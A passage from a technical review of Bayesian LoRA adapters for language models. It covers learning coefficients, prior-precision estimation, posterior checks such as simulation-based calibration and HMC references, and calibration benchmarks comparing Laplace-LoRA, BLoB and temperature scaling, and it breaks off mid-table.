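They prove that if this covariance distinguishes the true update from every other rank-r update, the coefficient is the known one for low-rank regression. For an m × d matrix and a true update of full rank r, it equals r(m + d − r)/2. With m = d = 4096 and r = 8, this is 32,736, only 32 less than half the number of adapter weights, so the redundancy of BA alone reduces the coefficient very little.

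The pretrained network can reduce the coefficient much further. In the 2 × 2 example, the adapter has rank 1 and the true update has a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. The coefficient is 3/2 when all four entries of the update affect the output. If the top-right entry has no effect, the coefficient falls to 1. In general, the coefficient near a given update is half the number of independent directions that affect the output to first order, plus a contribution from any remaining crossing. The coefficient for the whole model is the lowest value among all updates that are indistinguishable from the true one on the data, and this minimum may occur away from the true update.

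Adapters of the same rank can thus have very different coefficients in different layers, as sampled estimates on a RoBERTa model also suggest. The number of adapter weights is therefore a poor guide to how much data an adapter needs. But the theorem covers only one layer, a single numerical output with Gaussian noise, and a true update that the adapter can represent. It also describes the exact posterior, so it does not give the width of a Gaussian approximation. The linearity assumption holds best near the pretrained weights. When Ferry and colleagues fine-tuned networks on rotated digits, the error of the linear approximation eventually became about as large as the change in output that the approximation was meant to describe.

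### Prior scale and rank

Laplace-LoRA's Gaussian keeps the prior variance 1/λ in directions that the data do not inform, so the prior precision λ matters most there. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, Kuśmierczyk, da Silva and Sendera choose λ based on the size of the update that the prior implies.

Let every entry of B and A have a zero-centred Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ, so that λ = 1/σ². An entry of BA is a sum of r independent products BᵢₖAₖⱼ. Each product has variance σ² × σ² = σ⁴, so the entry has variance rσ⁴. The usual scaling by α/r multiplies this by (α/r)²:

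θ = (α/r)² × rσ⁴ = α²σ⁴/r = α²/(rλ²).

Solving for the precision gives λ = α/√(θr). If α and the update's prior variance θ are fixed, λ is proportional to r^(−1/2), so going from rank 8 to rank 32 halves the precision.

Different entries of the update are uncorrelated, so for small updates the variance of an output is about θ times its squared gradient with respect to the full weight matrix. Rank and σ affect this variance only through θ. Rank also affects the tails, which are heavier at low rank. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues recovered the rank from the tails in simulations, but they needed 10,000 draws from the prior, and a real task provides only one.

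### Estimating the scale before fine-tuning

Their estimator starts with the pretrained model's mistakes. For a yes/no question n, let eₙ be the label (1 or 0) minus the pretrained probability of "yes", and gₙ the gradient of that probability with respect to the weight matrix. Label noise is independent between questions, but one update has to account for all the labels. For two different questions this gives

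E[eₙeₘ] ≈ θ gₙ·gₘ.

A least-squares fit over all pairs yields

θ̂ = Σ eₙeₘ(gₙ·gₘ) / Σ (gₙ·gₘ)².

Suppose two questions have similar gradients and the pretrained model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for both. If both answers are "yes", both errors are 0.4, and their positive product raises the estimate θ̂. If one answer is "no", the errors are 0.4 and −0.6, and their negative product lowers θ̂. When θ̂ is negative or zero, the method sets λ to its maximum.

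The calculation needs one forward and backward pass over the training set and takes at most 40 seconds, compared with 30–40 minutes for fine-tuning. It uses the training labels, which the posterior then uses again, so the result is not strictly a prior. This double use probably matters little because the calculation estimates only one number.

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues first tested the estimator on small simulated networks with a known σ. On average, the positive estimates were within 4% of the true σ for regression and 6% for yes/no classification. Individual estimates had a standard deviation of 11–17%, which roughly doubles when converted to precision. The classification tasks had 400,000 examples each, and at the smallest scale 5% of these tasks gave no positive estimate.

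The tests covered only small updates, with an average output variance of at most 0.003, which is a standard deviation of about 0.05 in a probability. Larger updates bias the estimated precision upwards. Fine-tuning often changes probabilities by much more than 0.05, so the estimate is likely to make the prior too narrow on real tasks.

### Results on RoBERTa-large

The real tasks were classifying reviews as positive or negative (SST-2, MR and CR) and sorting news articles into four topics (AG News). Kuśmierczyk and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model that predicts masked words, on 64 to 4,096 examples. They set aside a fifth of the examples for validation. All methods used the same trained adapter and the same Laplace approximation with linearised predictions, and differed only in λ. The point estimate corresponds to an extremely large λ. The marginal-likelihood method uses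 the λ that makes the training data most probable on average over the prior, and validation search uses the λ with the lowest validation NLL.

The table shows test NLL averaged over the four tasks.

| Method | 64 examples | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Point estimate | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
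| Estimated λ | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Validation search | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Point estimate with temperature scaling | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Estimated λ with temperature scaling | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The estimated λ improved on the point estimate in all 46 runs and on marginal likelihood in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples. With 4,096 examples, marginal likelihood did better on MR and SST-2. The estimated λ also had roughly half the ECE of the point estimate, 0.045 compared with 0.093 with 64 examples and 0.027 compared with 0.060 with 4,096. Accuracy was almost unchanged.

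With 256 or more examples, however, temperature scaling gave the point estimate about the same NLL as validation search, and a slightly lower ECE than the estimated λ with its own temperature. On these test sets, the posterior therefore improved the predicted probabilities about as much as a single fitted temperature did. The posterior's advantage was at 64 examples, when only 13 were available for validation. Fitting a temperature on so few examples is unreliable, and on MR it raised the point estimate's NLL from 0.94 to 1.30.

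Marginal likelihood failed badly on small datasets, reducing accuracy from 86% to 40% on AG News with 64 examples. Its formula assumes that the trained adapter is at the posterior's peak, but the training, like Laplace-LoRA's, used no prior penalty. When Kuśmierczyk and colleagues trained the adapter with a penalty based on the estimated λ, marginal likelihood gave precisions close to that estimate and matched the estimate's NLL. The penalty also improved the point estimate's calibration, so the choice of λ after training mattered much less, but it reduced accuracy on the smallest training sets.

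### Detecting inputs from another task

They also used the mutual information between answer and weights to separate a task's own test inputs from those of another task. They measured this separation by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input has higher mutual information than a random familiar one, so chance is 0.5. For the three review tasks, with news articles as the unfamiliar inputs, the estimated λ gave an AUROC of 0.79–0.81. It did better than validation search in 30 of 34 runs and better than marginal likelihood in all 34.

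For AG News, with SST-2 reviews as the unfamiliar inputs, the estimated λ scored 0.83–0.90 and validation search scored 0.01–0.02 higher. Marginal likelihood scored 0.36 with 64 examples, which is worse than chance, and 0.95 with 4,096, the best result. The λ that gives the best probabilities on familiar inputs is therefore not always the best for detecting unfamiliar ones. The main comparison left out the point estimate, whose confidence could also flag unfamiliar inputs, so these scores do not show how much the posterior improves detection.

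### Why the best precision fell faster than predicted

To test the r^(−1/2) rule, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,024 examples of AG News and CR at ranks from 4 to 64 and looked for the precision λ with the lowest validation NLL. Under the rule, λ should fall by a factor of 4 from rank 4 to rank 64. The median best λ fell by a factor of 16 on AG News, from 2,512 to 158, and by a factor of 10 on CR, from 631 to 63. The fitted exponent was −0.99, so the best λ was nearly proportional to 1/r. On AG News, the NLL with the estimated λ rose from 0.37 at rank 4 to 0.49 at rank 64, while the NLL with the best λ stayed near 0.30. Temperature scaling removed this gap.

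The explanation is again the product of two matrices. Write each matrix as its trained value plus a deviation, B = B̂ + δB and A = Â + δA. Then

BA = B̂Â + (δB Â + B̂ δA) + δB δA.

The prior has its centre at zero, where B̂ and Â vanish, so only the last term remains. With the α/r scaling, its variance is α²/(rλ²), which gives the r^(−1/2) rule. A linearised prediction around the trained adapter keeps the middle terms and drops the last one, just as it ignored t² in the scalar example. If the deviations have variance 1/λ, the variance of an entry in the middle terms is

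(α²/(r²λ)) × (Σₖ Âₖⱼ² + Σₖ B̂ᵢₖ²).

Each sum has r terms, so if the size of the trained entries does not depend on the rank, the sums grow in proportion to r and the variance is proportional to 1/(rλ). To keep the variance constant, λ must fall as 1/r, so going from rank 8 to rank 32 requires a quarter of the precision instead of half. The measured logit variances depended on r and λ in this way.

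The rule is therefore correct for the prior but gives the wrong λ for linearised predictions at high rank. Running the network with sampled weights would keep the middle terms and the last one. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues expect the best precision to fall at a rate between r^(−1/2) and 1/r in that case, but did not test this.

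## Measuring underdispersion against a reference posterior or known parameters

Unlike linear regression, an adapter has no exact posterior available for comparison, so a direct test of its approximate posterior needs a substitute. This can be a reference posterior from a slower, more accurate sampler, or the known parameters of an adapter used to simulate the labels. Scores on held-out questions cannot replace these tests, because an approximation with far too much spread can outscore the exact posterior.

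### Variance ratios

The simplest measure divides the approximate variance by the reference variance. One can do this for a single weight, or for the model's output on a question x, such as the difference between two answers' logits:

R(x) = Var_q[f(x)] / Var_ref[f(x)].

Odgers and colleagues used this ratio for linear regression. A value below 1 means the approximation's prediction for x is underdispersed. For a language model, one usually has to estimate these variances from draws. If the output is roughly Gaussian, a variance estimated from ten draws has a relative standard error of 47%, compared with 10% for 200 draws. Ten draws are therefore too few for this test, though they may be enough to average predictions.

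Variance ratios for individual adapter weights are nearly meaningless, because changing the sign of both A and B leaves the model unchanged. Suppose an entry of A has a trained value of 0.02, and the posterior around that adapter has a standard deviation of 0.005. The exact posterior also contains the mirror image at −0.02, so the entry's full variance is 0.02² + 0.005² = 0.000425. A Gaussian that matches the posterior perfectly around the trained adapter has a variance of 0.005² = 0.000025, so its ratio is 0.06, even though including the mirror image would not change any prediction. If the reference sampler never reaches the mirror image, the same Gaussian has a ratio of 1.

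Predictions also depend on how they are computed from the distribution over the weights. Roy and colleagues tested Laplace approximations on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Networks with weights sampled from the Gaussian had an accuracy of 15.7%, linearised predictions had 93.0%, and the point estimate had 98.8%. A useful ratio therefore compares outputs rather than weights, and the outputs should be computed the same way the method computes its predictions.

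### Interval coverage

A variance ratio can be converted into interval coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true value. Suppose the exact posterior for an output is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the approximation has the right mean but 0.19 of the variance, the ratio for each weight in the two-weight regression example. The approximation's standard deviation is √0.19 = 0.436, so its nominal 90% interval extends 1.645 × 0.436 = 0.717 either side of the mean. That range contains 53% of the exact posterior's mass, so the interval covers the true value about 53% of the time. With a variance ratio of 1.9, coverage is 98%.

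Low coverage can result from a misplaced centre as well as from too little variance. If a 90% interval has the right width but its centre is always one posterior standard deviation too high, it covers the true value 74% of the time.

Pooling questions can also hide errors. If 83% of questions have a variance ratio of 1.9 and the other 17% have a ratio of 0.19, overall coverage of the 90% interval is still 90%. Familiar and unfamiliar questions therefore need separate coverage figures.

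The true output for a real question is unknown because the data contain only the correct answer, so measuring the coverage of outputs requires simulated data.

### Simulation-based calibration

A single simulation is weak evidence of whether a posterior is computed correctly. Suppose an unknown quantity has a standard normal prior and a true value of 0, and one observation with noise variance 1 is 2.1. The exact posterior has mean 1.05 and variance 0.5, so its 80% interval runs from 0.14 to 1.96 and misses the true value. Faulty code that sets both the prior and noise variances to 10 gives the same mean with variance 5, and its interval includes the true value. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues use a similar example in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) to argue for running many simulations, each with a true value drawn from the prior.

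For an adapter, the procedure would be:

1. Draw A and B from the prior.
2. Run the model with this adapter on the training questions, and draw a label for each question from its predicted probabilities.
3. Fit the approximate posterior to these labels in the usual way.
4. Choose a test question, compute the drawn adapter's output, and count how many of L outputs from the approximate posterior are lower. This count is the rank, from 0 to L.
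5. Repeat with new adapters and plot a histogram of the ranks.

Given the simulated labels, the adapter that produced them is a draw from the exact posterior. If the approximation is exact, the true output and the L sampled outputs come from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely. If the approximation is too narrow, the true output often falls above or below all or most of the samples, and the histogram of ranks is U-shaped. If the approximation had the right mean and a variance ratio of 0.19, about 24% of true outputs would fall in the lowest twentieth of the ranks and 24% in the highest twentieth, instead of 5% each. Overdispersion produces a hump in the middle of the histogram, and a consistent error in the approximation's centre makes the histogram lopsided.

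A U shape can have causes other than underdispersion. Talts and colleagues found that correlated posterior draws, which are common in Markov chains, also push ranks to the extremes. Random errors in the posterior's centre have the same effect. If the width is right but the centre's error has the same standard deviation as the posterior, a 90% interval covers the true value only 76% of the time. Fine-tuning from different random seeds gives different centres, so part of a U shape could come from the optimiser.

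A poor posterior can still produce a flat histogram. A method that ignored the labels and always returned the prior would produce one, because the true adapter is also a draw from the prior. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) adds that errors of different kinds can cancel across the simulations. Talts and colleagues stress that the test checks only the computation. If the prior and likelihood describe the real task badly, the simulated datasets will not resemble the real one.

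For adapters, the ranked quantity should again be an output, because fine-tuning can end near the mirror image of the true adapter.

### The importance-sampling diagnostic

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, proposed a test that uses the actual dataset and needs no reference sampler. It draws S adapters from the approximation q and computes for each one

rₛ = p(D | θₛ) p(θₛ) / q(θₛ).

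The numerator of each ratio is the exact posterior density up to a constant, and the constant doesn't affect the test. If q is too narrow, it rarely samples the outer parts of the posterior, and the few draws that land there have very large ratios. The method fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest ratios, about 95 of them when S is 1,000. The fitted shape parameter, k̂, measures how heavy their tail is. Yao and colleagues treat q as close enough to the posterior when k̂ is below 0.5, as imperfect but usable between 0.5 and 0.7, and as unreliable above 0.7.

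When both distributions are Gaussian with the same mean, the shape parameter that k̂ estimates has a simple form. If q is too narrow in at least one direction,

k = 1 − (lowest variance ratio in any direction).

When the lowest ratio is 0.19, k = 0.81, and the threshold of k = 0.7 corresponds to a ratio of 0.3. Excess variance does not raise k, so in the Gaussian case k tests only for underdispersion.

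The diagnostic detected failures that other measures missed. In a linear regression with 100 inputs, k̂ was 0.61 after careful optimisation but 4.4 when training stopped at the software's default tolerance. As the inputs to a logistic regression became more correlated, k̂ rose overall, although the fit's test score improved and was better than the exact posterior's. The example most like an adapter had 7,129 gene measurements for 72 leukaemia patients. The variational fit took minutes and exact sampling took hours, but k̂ was 9.8, partly because a Gaussian cannot represent weights whose posterior has two peaks.

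A Gaussian around one adapter also misses the mirror image, but this does not affect k̂ because, as Yao and colleagues point out, the diagnostic cannot detect a separate peak that q never samples. This limitation is serious only when the missing peak makes different predictions.

With millions of weights, k̂ is probably too strict to be useful. Suppose q has 95% of the correct variance for each of 6 million independent weights. The true k is 0.05, but the log ratio has a standard deviation of about 87 across draws. One draw would outweigh all the others, and k̂ from any practical sample would be very large, even though a 5% error in variance hardly affects predictions. We can't simply apply the test to a single output instead, because that requires the output's exact posterior density.

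### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a reference

The best-known reference posteriors for neural networks come from *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), which used HMC. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the negative log posterior. It gives the particle a random push, follows it for many small steps using gradients from the whole dataset, then accepts or rejects the endpoint so that the step size does not bias the result.

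The main networks were a 20-layer image classifier trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs and a recurrent network trained on IMDB film reviews. On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step needed a gradient over all the images. Three chains gave 720 samples after the early ones were discarded, using as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training. The software could spread the work over 512 specialised chips.

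Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues then used agreement and total variation to compare HMC with methods that need less compute on the CIFAR-10 test images. Agreement is the share of images on which both methods give the same top answer. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. For example, the value for one image is 0.1 if one method assigns two classes 0.7 and 0.3 and the other assigns 0.8 and 0.2.

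| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Langevin sampling with momentum and a cyclical learning rate | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Plain Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational fit | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
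| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The first row shows the total variation between HMC chains, which was 0.074. Relative to that baseline, the ensemble was fairly close to the reference and the mean-field fit was further away. On corrupted images, total variation from the reference rose to 0.220 for the ensemble and 0.245 for the mean-field fit, compared with 0.133 between HMC chains.

The entropies of the predictions, unlike total variation, show whether a method is too confident or too cautious. Both the ensemble and the mean-field fit were more confident than HMC. They were also better calibrated, because HMC's confidence was below its accuracy. The linear theorem would instead suggest that the mean-field fit is less confident than HMC on familiar inputs. The fit was probably more confident because it started from one trained network and stayed near it, whereas each HMC chain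 passed through regions with quite different predictions.

Both measures in the table also use only the averaged prediction, so testing epistemic uncertainty requires the reference's predictive variance or mutual information as well.

### When the reference has not converged

A reference posterior is reliable only if it was sampled well. One check, R̂ (R-hat), compares the variance of the pooled chains with the variance within each chain, and is near 1 when the chains cover the same range. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. It was also below 1.1 for most individual weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different regions of the weight space. The predictions are therefore a better reference than the weights.

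R̂ cannot detect a region that every chain has missed, so poor mixing in the reference can make a narrow approximation look better than it is. If the reference captures only half the true variance, an approximation with a true variance ratio of 0.19 appears to have a ratio of 0.38, and its 90% interval appears to cover 69% instead of 53%. The convergence measure that Sahin and colleagues use for RA-LMC has a similar weakness, since it can be near zero even when separate peaks have the wrong proportions.

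Later work has reduced the compute needed to build references for small networks. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) starts several chains from separately optimised networks. After 1,000 warm-up iterations, each chain provides 1,000 samples from a version of HMC that sets its path length automatically. No experiment took more than 12 hours on a laptop. However, if the chains stay near their starting points, the number of chains that start in a region determines that region's weight in the reference, much as in an ensemble.

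Samplers can also be tested on models where the correct answer is known. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices without any nonlinearity, with up to about 100 million weights. The learning coefficients of these networks are known, and the benchmark scores samplers on how closely they estimate the coefficient near a chosen weight setting. The best samplers adapted the step size for each weight. The test is relevant to adapters because the adapter update BA is also a product of matrices, but a sampler could estimate the learning coefficient correctly and still misstate the variance for a particular question.

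### References for language-model adapters

Researchers who fit Bayesian adapters usually say they don't sample the posterior because it takes too much computation. Dubovik and colleagues describe the exact posterior as intractable, and *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction Analysis* (2025) cites the computation needed to run Markov chains over millions of adapter weights as a reason to use a Laplace approximation.

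Existing simulations with known true values do not show whether the fitted posterior has the right spread. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues carried out the first two steps of simulation-based calibration to test their estimator of the prior's scale, but they did not check the posterior's spread by ranking the true outputs among posterior draws.

A posterior over the last layer alone is much easier to check. If only the last layer's weight matrix is random, the logits are linear in it. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior then has a single peak, so long chains should sample it well. If the last layer instead has an adapter with both factors random, the posterior again has mirror images and curved valleys, because the logits depend on the product BA. A last-layer reference may also leave out most of the uncertainty, since Yang and colleagues found that nearly all of Laplace-LoRA's logit variance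 could come from earlier layers.

### Sampled learning coefficients compared with a quadratic approximation

Ferry and colleagues made the closest comparison of this kind on adapters. They sampled posteriors to estimate learning coefficients and compared each estimate with the value that a Laplace approximation implies.

One estimator uses samples drawn with the likelihood's temperature raised to log n, where n is the number of examples. It multiplies the variance of the total training NLL across these samples by 1/(log n)². If the NLL is quadratic, each direction that the data determine well contributes ½ to the result. The Laplace value therefore counts the directions with noticeable curvature at the fitted adapter. A higher sampled value means the data also constrain the weights in ways this curvature does not capture.

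Their main sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, takes Langevin steps and, like HMC, accepts or rejects each one. They ran four independent sets of chains, each with 12 temperatures. In the results below, a Gaussian prior centred on the fitted adapter kept the samples near it.

The first experiment used features from a small frozen network and 2,000 simulated examples, so the true update was known. The sampled estimates agreed with the Laplace value in every layer when the update and the adapter both had rank 2, but were far above it when the update had rank 1 and the adapter had rank 8. With the rank-8 adapter, the spare components of A and B are both near zero. The data still limit their product, but the curvature that a Laplace approximation relies on is close to zero.

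The second experiment adapted networks trained on upright digits to 500 images rotated by 25 degrees, with a rank-8 adapter on one layer at a time. The estimates agreed with the Laplace value except for the first layer of a fully connected network and the first block of a small transformer.

The third used RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model, and 512 sentence pairs with similarity scores. Each adapter had 12,288 weights in a single query or value projection. Ferry and colleagues linearised the network's response to the update. The standard formula for low-rank regression gives a coefficient of 6,112, but every estimate was below 256, half the number of examples. They also report that the Laplace approximation alone did not determine the coefficient.

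The agreement in many layers is encouraging for Laplace methods, but the exceptions matter because the correct rank for a real task is unknown. A learning coefficient summarises how much the total loss varies, so it does not give a variance ratio or interval coverage for any question. The comparison also used a raised temperature and only one adapted layer, whereas Laplace-LoRA covers many layers and adds Kronecker factors and compression.

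### Billion-parameter models

No published study appears to have compared the approximate posterior of an adapter on a billion-parameter model with a validated reference. Claims that such posteriors are too narrow or too wide therefore rest on theory, results from smaller networks, or indirect evidence from predictions.

Results from small models may not hold for larger ones because the errors can depend strongly on size, as the mean-field fit's errors did in linear regression. The image classifiers in the HMC study were also trained from scratch on tens of thousands of images, while an adapter starts from a pretrained model and may have only a few hundred training examples.

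Some direct tests look feasible even at this scale. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 simulations per histogram bar, so a ten-bar histogram needs 200 fits. Shi and colleagues took 338 seconds to fine-tune on the small Winogrande set, so 200 runs would take about 19 hours, plus the time to fit and sample each posterior.

A reference for linearised predictions would also be feasible. Under the prior, the linearised outputs on the training questions are Gaussian with covariance JJᵀ/λ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the adapter weights and λ is the prior precision. For 640 two-choice questions this is a 640 × 640 matrix, however many weights the adapter has. The posterior over those 640 outputs has a single peak, so HMC should sample it reliably, and the outputs for new questions follow from the same derivatives. Comparing Laplace-LoRA with this reference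 would measure the combined error from its Gaussian form, independent layers, Kronecker factors and compression, but not the error from linearising the network.

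## Calibration on held-out questions from the training task

Researchers have no validated reference posterior for large models, so they mostly judge Bayesian adapters by their predictions on held-out questions from the fine-tuning dataset. Bayesian adapters often score far better than a point estimate when training data are scarce. But temperature scaling, which fits a single number and puts no distribution over the weights, often scores about as well.

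### The multiple-choice protocol

Yang and colleagues introduced the test that most later papers have used. They fine-tuned Llama 2 separately on six datasets: the small and medium Winogrande sets, OpenBookQA, BoolQ, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. They compared only the model's logits for the answer tokens, such as A, B, C and D. This turns the language model into a classifier, so accuracy, NLL and ECE can be computed directly from its probabilities. The protocol does not test longer written answers.

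Their first experiment used no validation set. They scored every method after 5,000 training steps and chose Laplace-LoRA's prior precision on the training data. On the small Winogrande set, Laplace-LoRA cut ECE from 31.2% to 2.1% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 67.3% compared with 67.4%. An ensemble of three adapters reduced ECE only to 24.7%. On BoolQ, the largest dataset, the point estimate was already fairly well calibrated, so there was little room for improvement.

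They then set aside a fifth of the training data for validation and used the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. This let them add temperature scaling to the comparison and tune Laplace-LoRA's prior precision on the validation questions. The table gives NLL in both experiments.

| Dataset | Point estimate, no validation set | Laplace-LoRA, no validation set | Point estimate, with validation set | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA, with validation set |
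|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 3.15 | 0.60 | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Winogrande, medium | 1.51 | 0.63 | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.28 | 0.88 | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.26 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

With a validation set, temperature scaling achieved roughly 85% or more of Laplace-LoRA's improvement in NLL on five of the datasets, and less than half of it on OpenBookQA. Laplace-LoRA had the lower ECE on every dataset except ARC-Challenge.

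Yang and colleagues also argue that Laplace-LoRA is useful because it does not need a validation set, and the table partly supports this. On four of the six datasets, Laplace-LoRA tuned on training data alone had a lower NLL than temperature scaling with a validation set. However, the comparison is confounded because the runs without a validation set used all the data for training and stopped at a different step.

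### Bayesian Adaptation Gym

Later papers, including the one that introduced BLoB, adopted this protocol and mostly tested models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Samplawski and colleagues built their June 2026 benchmark, Bayesian Adaptation Gym, to cover more models and datasets. It includes five Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and three vision-language models with 2 to 8 billion. The researchers train each method for 5,000 steps with four random seeds, and they average ten predictions for methods that need sampling. They take method-specific settings from each method's original implementation.

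One of their criticisms of the older datasets is that fine-tuning barely improves accuracy on some of them. They call the possible improvement "headroom". A model that already answers the questions correctly gains little from an adapter, so the benchmark adds tasks on which the pretrained model does poorly. Circuit Logic requires working out whether a Boolean circuit outputs true or false, SLAKE contains yes/no questions about medical images, SymbolicRegressionQA requires choosing which of four equations matches a plotted curve, and MathVerse contains mathematics problems with diagrams.

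The table gives results for the models with 8 billion weights. The last four columns are NLL after fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Point estimate | Temperature scaling | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 0.912 | 0.918 | 0.833 | 0.277 | 0.258 | 0.264 |
| Winogrande, small | 640 | 0.511 | 0.760 | 2.614 | 0.583 | 0.613 | 0.648 |
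| SLAKE | 1,681 | 0.789 | 0.892 | 0.980 | 0.270 | 0.276 | 0.265 |
| MathVerse | 1,465 | 0.502 | 0.513 | 4.757 | 1.136 | 1.218 | 1.072 |
| Circuit Logic | 10,000 | 0.387 | 0.842 | 0.294 | 0.292 | 0.311 | 0.356 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | 10,000 | 0.673 | 0.966 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.102 | 0.141 |

The benchmark's detailed results list ARC-Challenge accuracy after fine-tuning as 0.912, not 0.918. If 0.912 is right, fine-tuning did not improve accuracy on that task. On Circuit Logic, the starting accuracy of 0.387 is below chance. In a separate test on the same circuits, several adapters scored exactly 0.613, or 1 − 0.387, with no variation between seeds. Probably one answer is correct for 61.3% of the questions, and the pretrained model always gave the other one. If so, fine-tuning beat always giving the more common answer by 0.23, which is half the apparent gain.

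Training set size seems to matter more for calibration than headroom does. The two datasets with 10,000 examples have plenty of headroom, but their point estimates are already well calibrated, and BLoB and ScalaBL make NLL worse. On the four smaller datasets, the point estimate has a very high NLL, and both methods reduce it greatly, by about as much as temperature scaling does.

ScalaBL answered 58.4% of the MathVerse questions correctly, compared with 51.3% for the point estimate. Temperature scaling cannot improve accuracy, because dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which answer has the highest probability. The test set has only 315 questions, so ScalaBL's gain is about 22 questions, but BLoB also improved accuracy, to 56.9%.

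### Results across model sizes

On OpenBookQA, the NLLs of temperature scaling and BLoB differed by at most 0.004 for the models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, BLoB had an NLL of 0.741 and temperature scaling had 0.782. TFB had a higher NLL than temperature scaling at every size, although its ECE was slightly lower for the largest model.

Temperature scaling was not always among the best methods. For the 14-billion-weight model, it reduced NLL from 0.281 to 0.158, while ScalaBL reached 0.134 and an ensemble of ten adapters reached 0.131. The ensemble was also the most accurate, at 95.7% compared with 94.6%, but the difference is only five or six questions out of 500.

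Samplawski and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with Gemma 3, a model family from Google. On the small Winogrande set, BLoB reduced the 4-billion-weight model's NLL from 4.18 to 0.64 and ScalaBL reduced it to 0.63, with little or no gain in accuracy. The improvement over a point estimate is therefore not specific to Qwen3. The Gemma 3 comparison did not include temperature scaling, so it does not show whether that simpler correction would have been enough.

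### The effect of training-set size

Winogrande has nested training sets that share one test set, so one can vary the amount of training data while keeping the task the same. The table gives NLL for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 3.030 | 2.614 | 1.415 | 0.362 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.636 | 0.583 | 0.516 | 0.369 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.652 | 0.605 | 0.466 | 0.338 |
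| BLoB | 0.722 | 0.613 | 0.439 | 0.356 |
| ScalaBL | 0.803 | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.390 |
| TFB | 2.060 | 1.867 | 0.993 | 0.361 |
| Ensemble of ten | 2.540 | 1.803 | 0.738 | 0.358 |

The Bayesian advantage over the point estimate almost disappears as the training set grows. BLoB's NLL is 2.3 lower with 160 examples and only 0.006 lower with 10,234. The gap could be shrinking partly because each training example is repeated fewer times.

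Temperature scaling has the lowest NLL on the two smallest sets, although a posterior might be expected to help most there. But the ranking depends on the score. With 160 examples, BLoB is more accurate than the temperature-scaled point estimate (73.9% vs. 71.7%) and has a better Brier score (0.390 vs. 0.413) and a slightly lower ECE. Its NLL of 0.722 is still worse than the 0.693 from assigning 50% to each answer, so it must make some very confident mistakes.

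With 10,234 examples, ScalaBL is better calibrated than the point estimate but less accurate. Its ECE is 0.023 compared with 0.053, and its accuracy is 82.5% compared with 85.9%. Its NLL is also worse.

### A problem with the validation questions

The temperature-scaling baseline on Winogrande had an unrealistic advantage because Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on 30,164 labelled questions, 189 times as many as the 160 in the smallest training set. Anyone with that many labels would train on most of them, since the adapter trained on 10,234 examples had a far lower NLL than any method trained on 160.

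The temperature-scaling baseline may also have been at a disadvantage. With the largest training set, temperature scaling increased NLL for all five models. For Qwen3-0.6B, it raised NLL from 0.700 to 0.750, which is worse than guessing. A temperature of 1 would have left the predictions unchanged, and it is almost impossible to overfit a single number to 30,164 examples, so either the optimiser failed to find the best temperature or the validation questions differ from the test questions. The latter is plausible because the validation questions are those found only in Winogrande's extra-large training set. A temperature fitted to better-matched questions might have given better results than those in the table.

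These results also show that temperature scaling can correct confidence too much or too little if the validation questions are unrepresentative, because it adjusts the average confidence on those questions. A posterior fitted to the training data avoids this risk, but its prior and other settings can be wrong.

### Eleven methods on one model

In October 2026, Sahin and colleagues compared RA-LMC with the nine methods in Bayesian Adaptation Gym and with SG-LMC, a Langevin sampler that uses ordinary batch gradients. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B on OpenBookQA, averaged over four seeds.

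| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, MLE | 91.40% | 0.617 | 0.151 | 0.070 |
| Point estimate, MAP | 91.50% | 0.583 | 0.147 | 0.069 |
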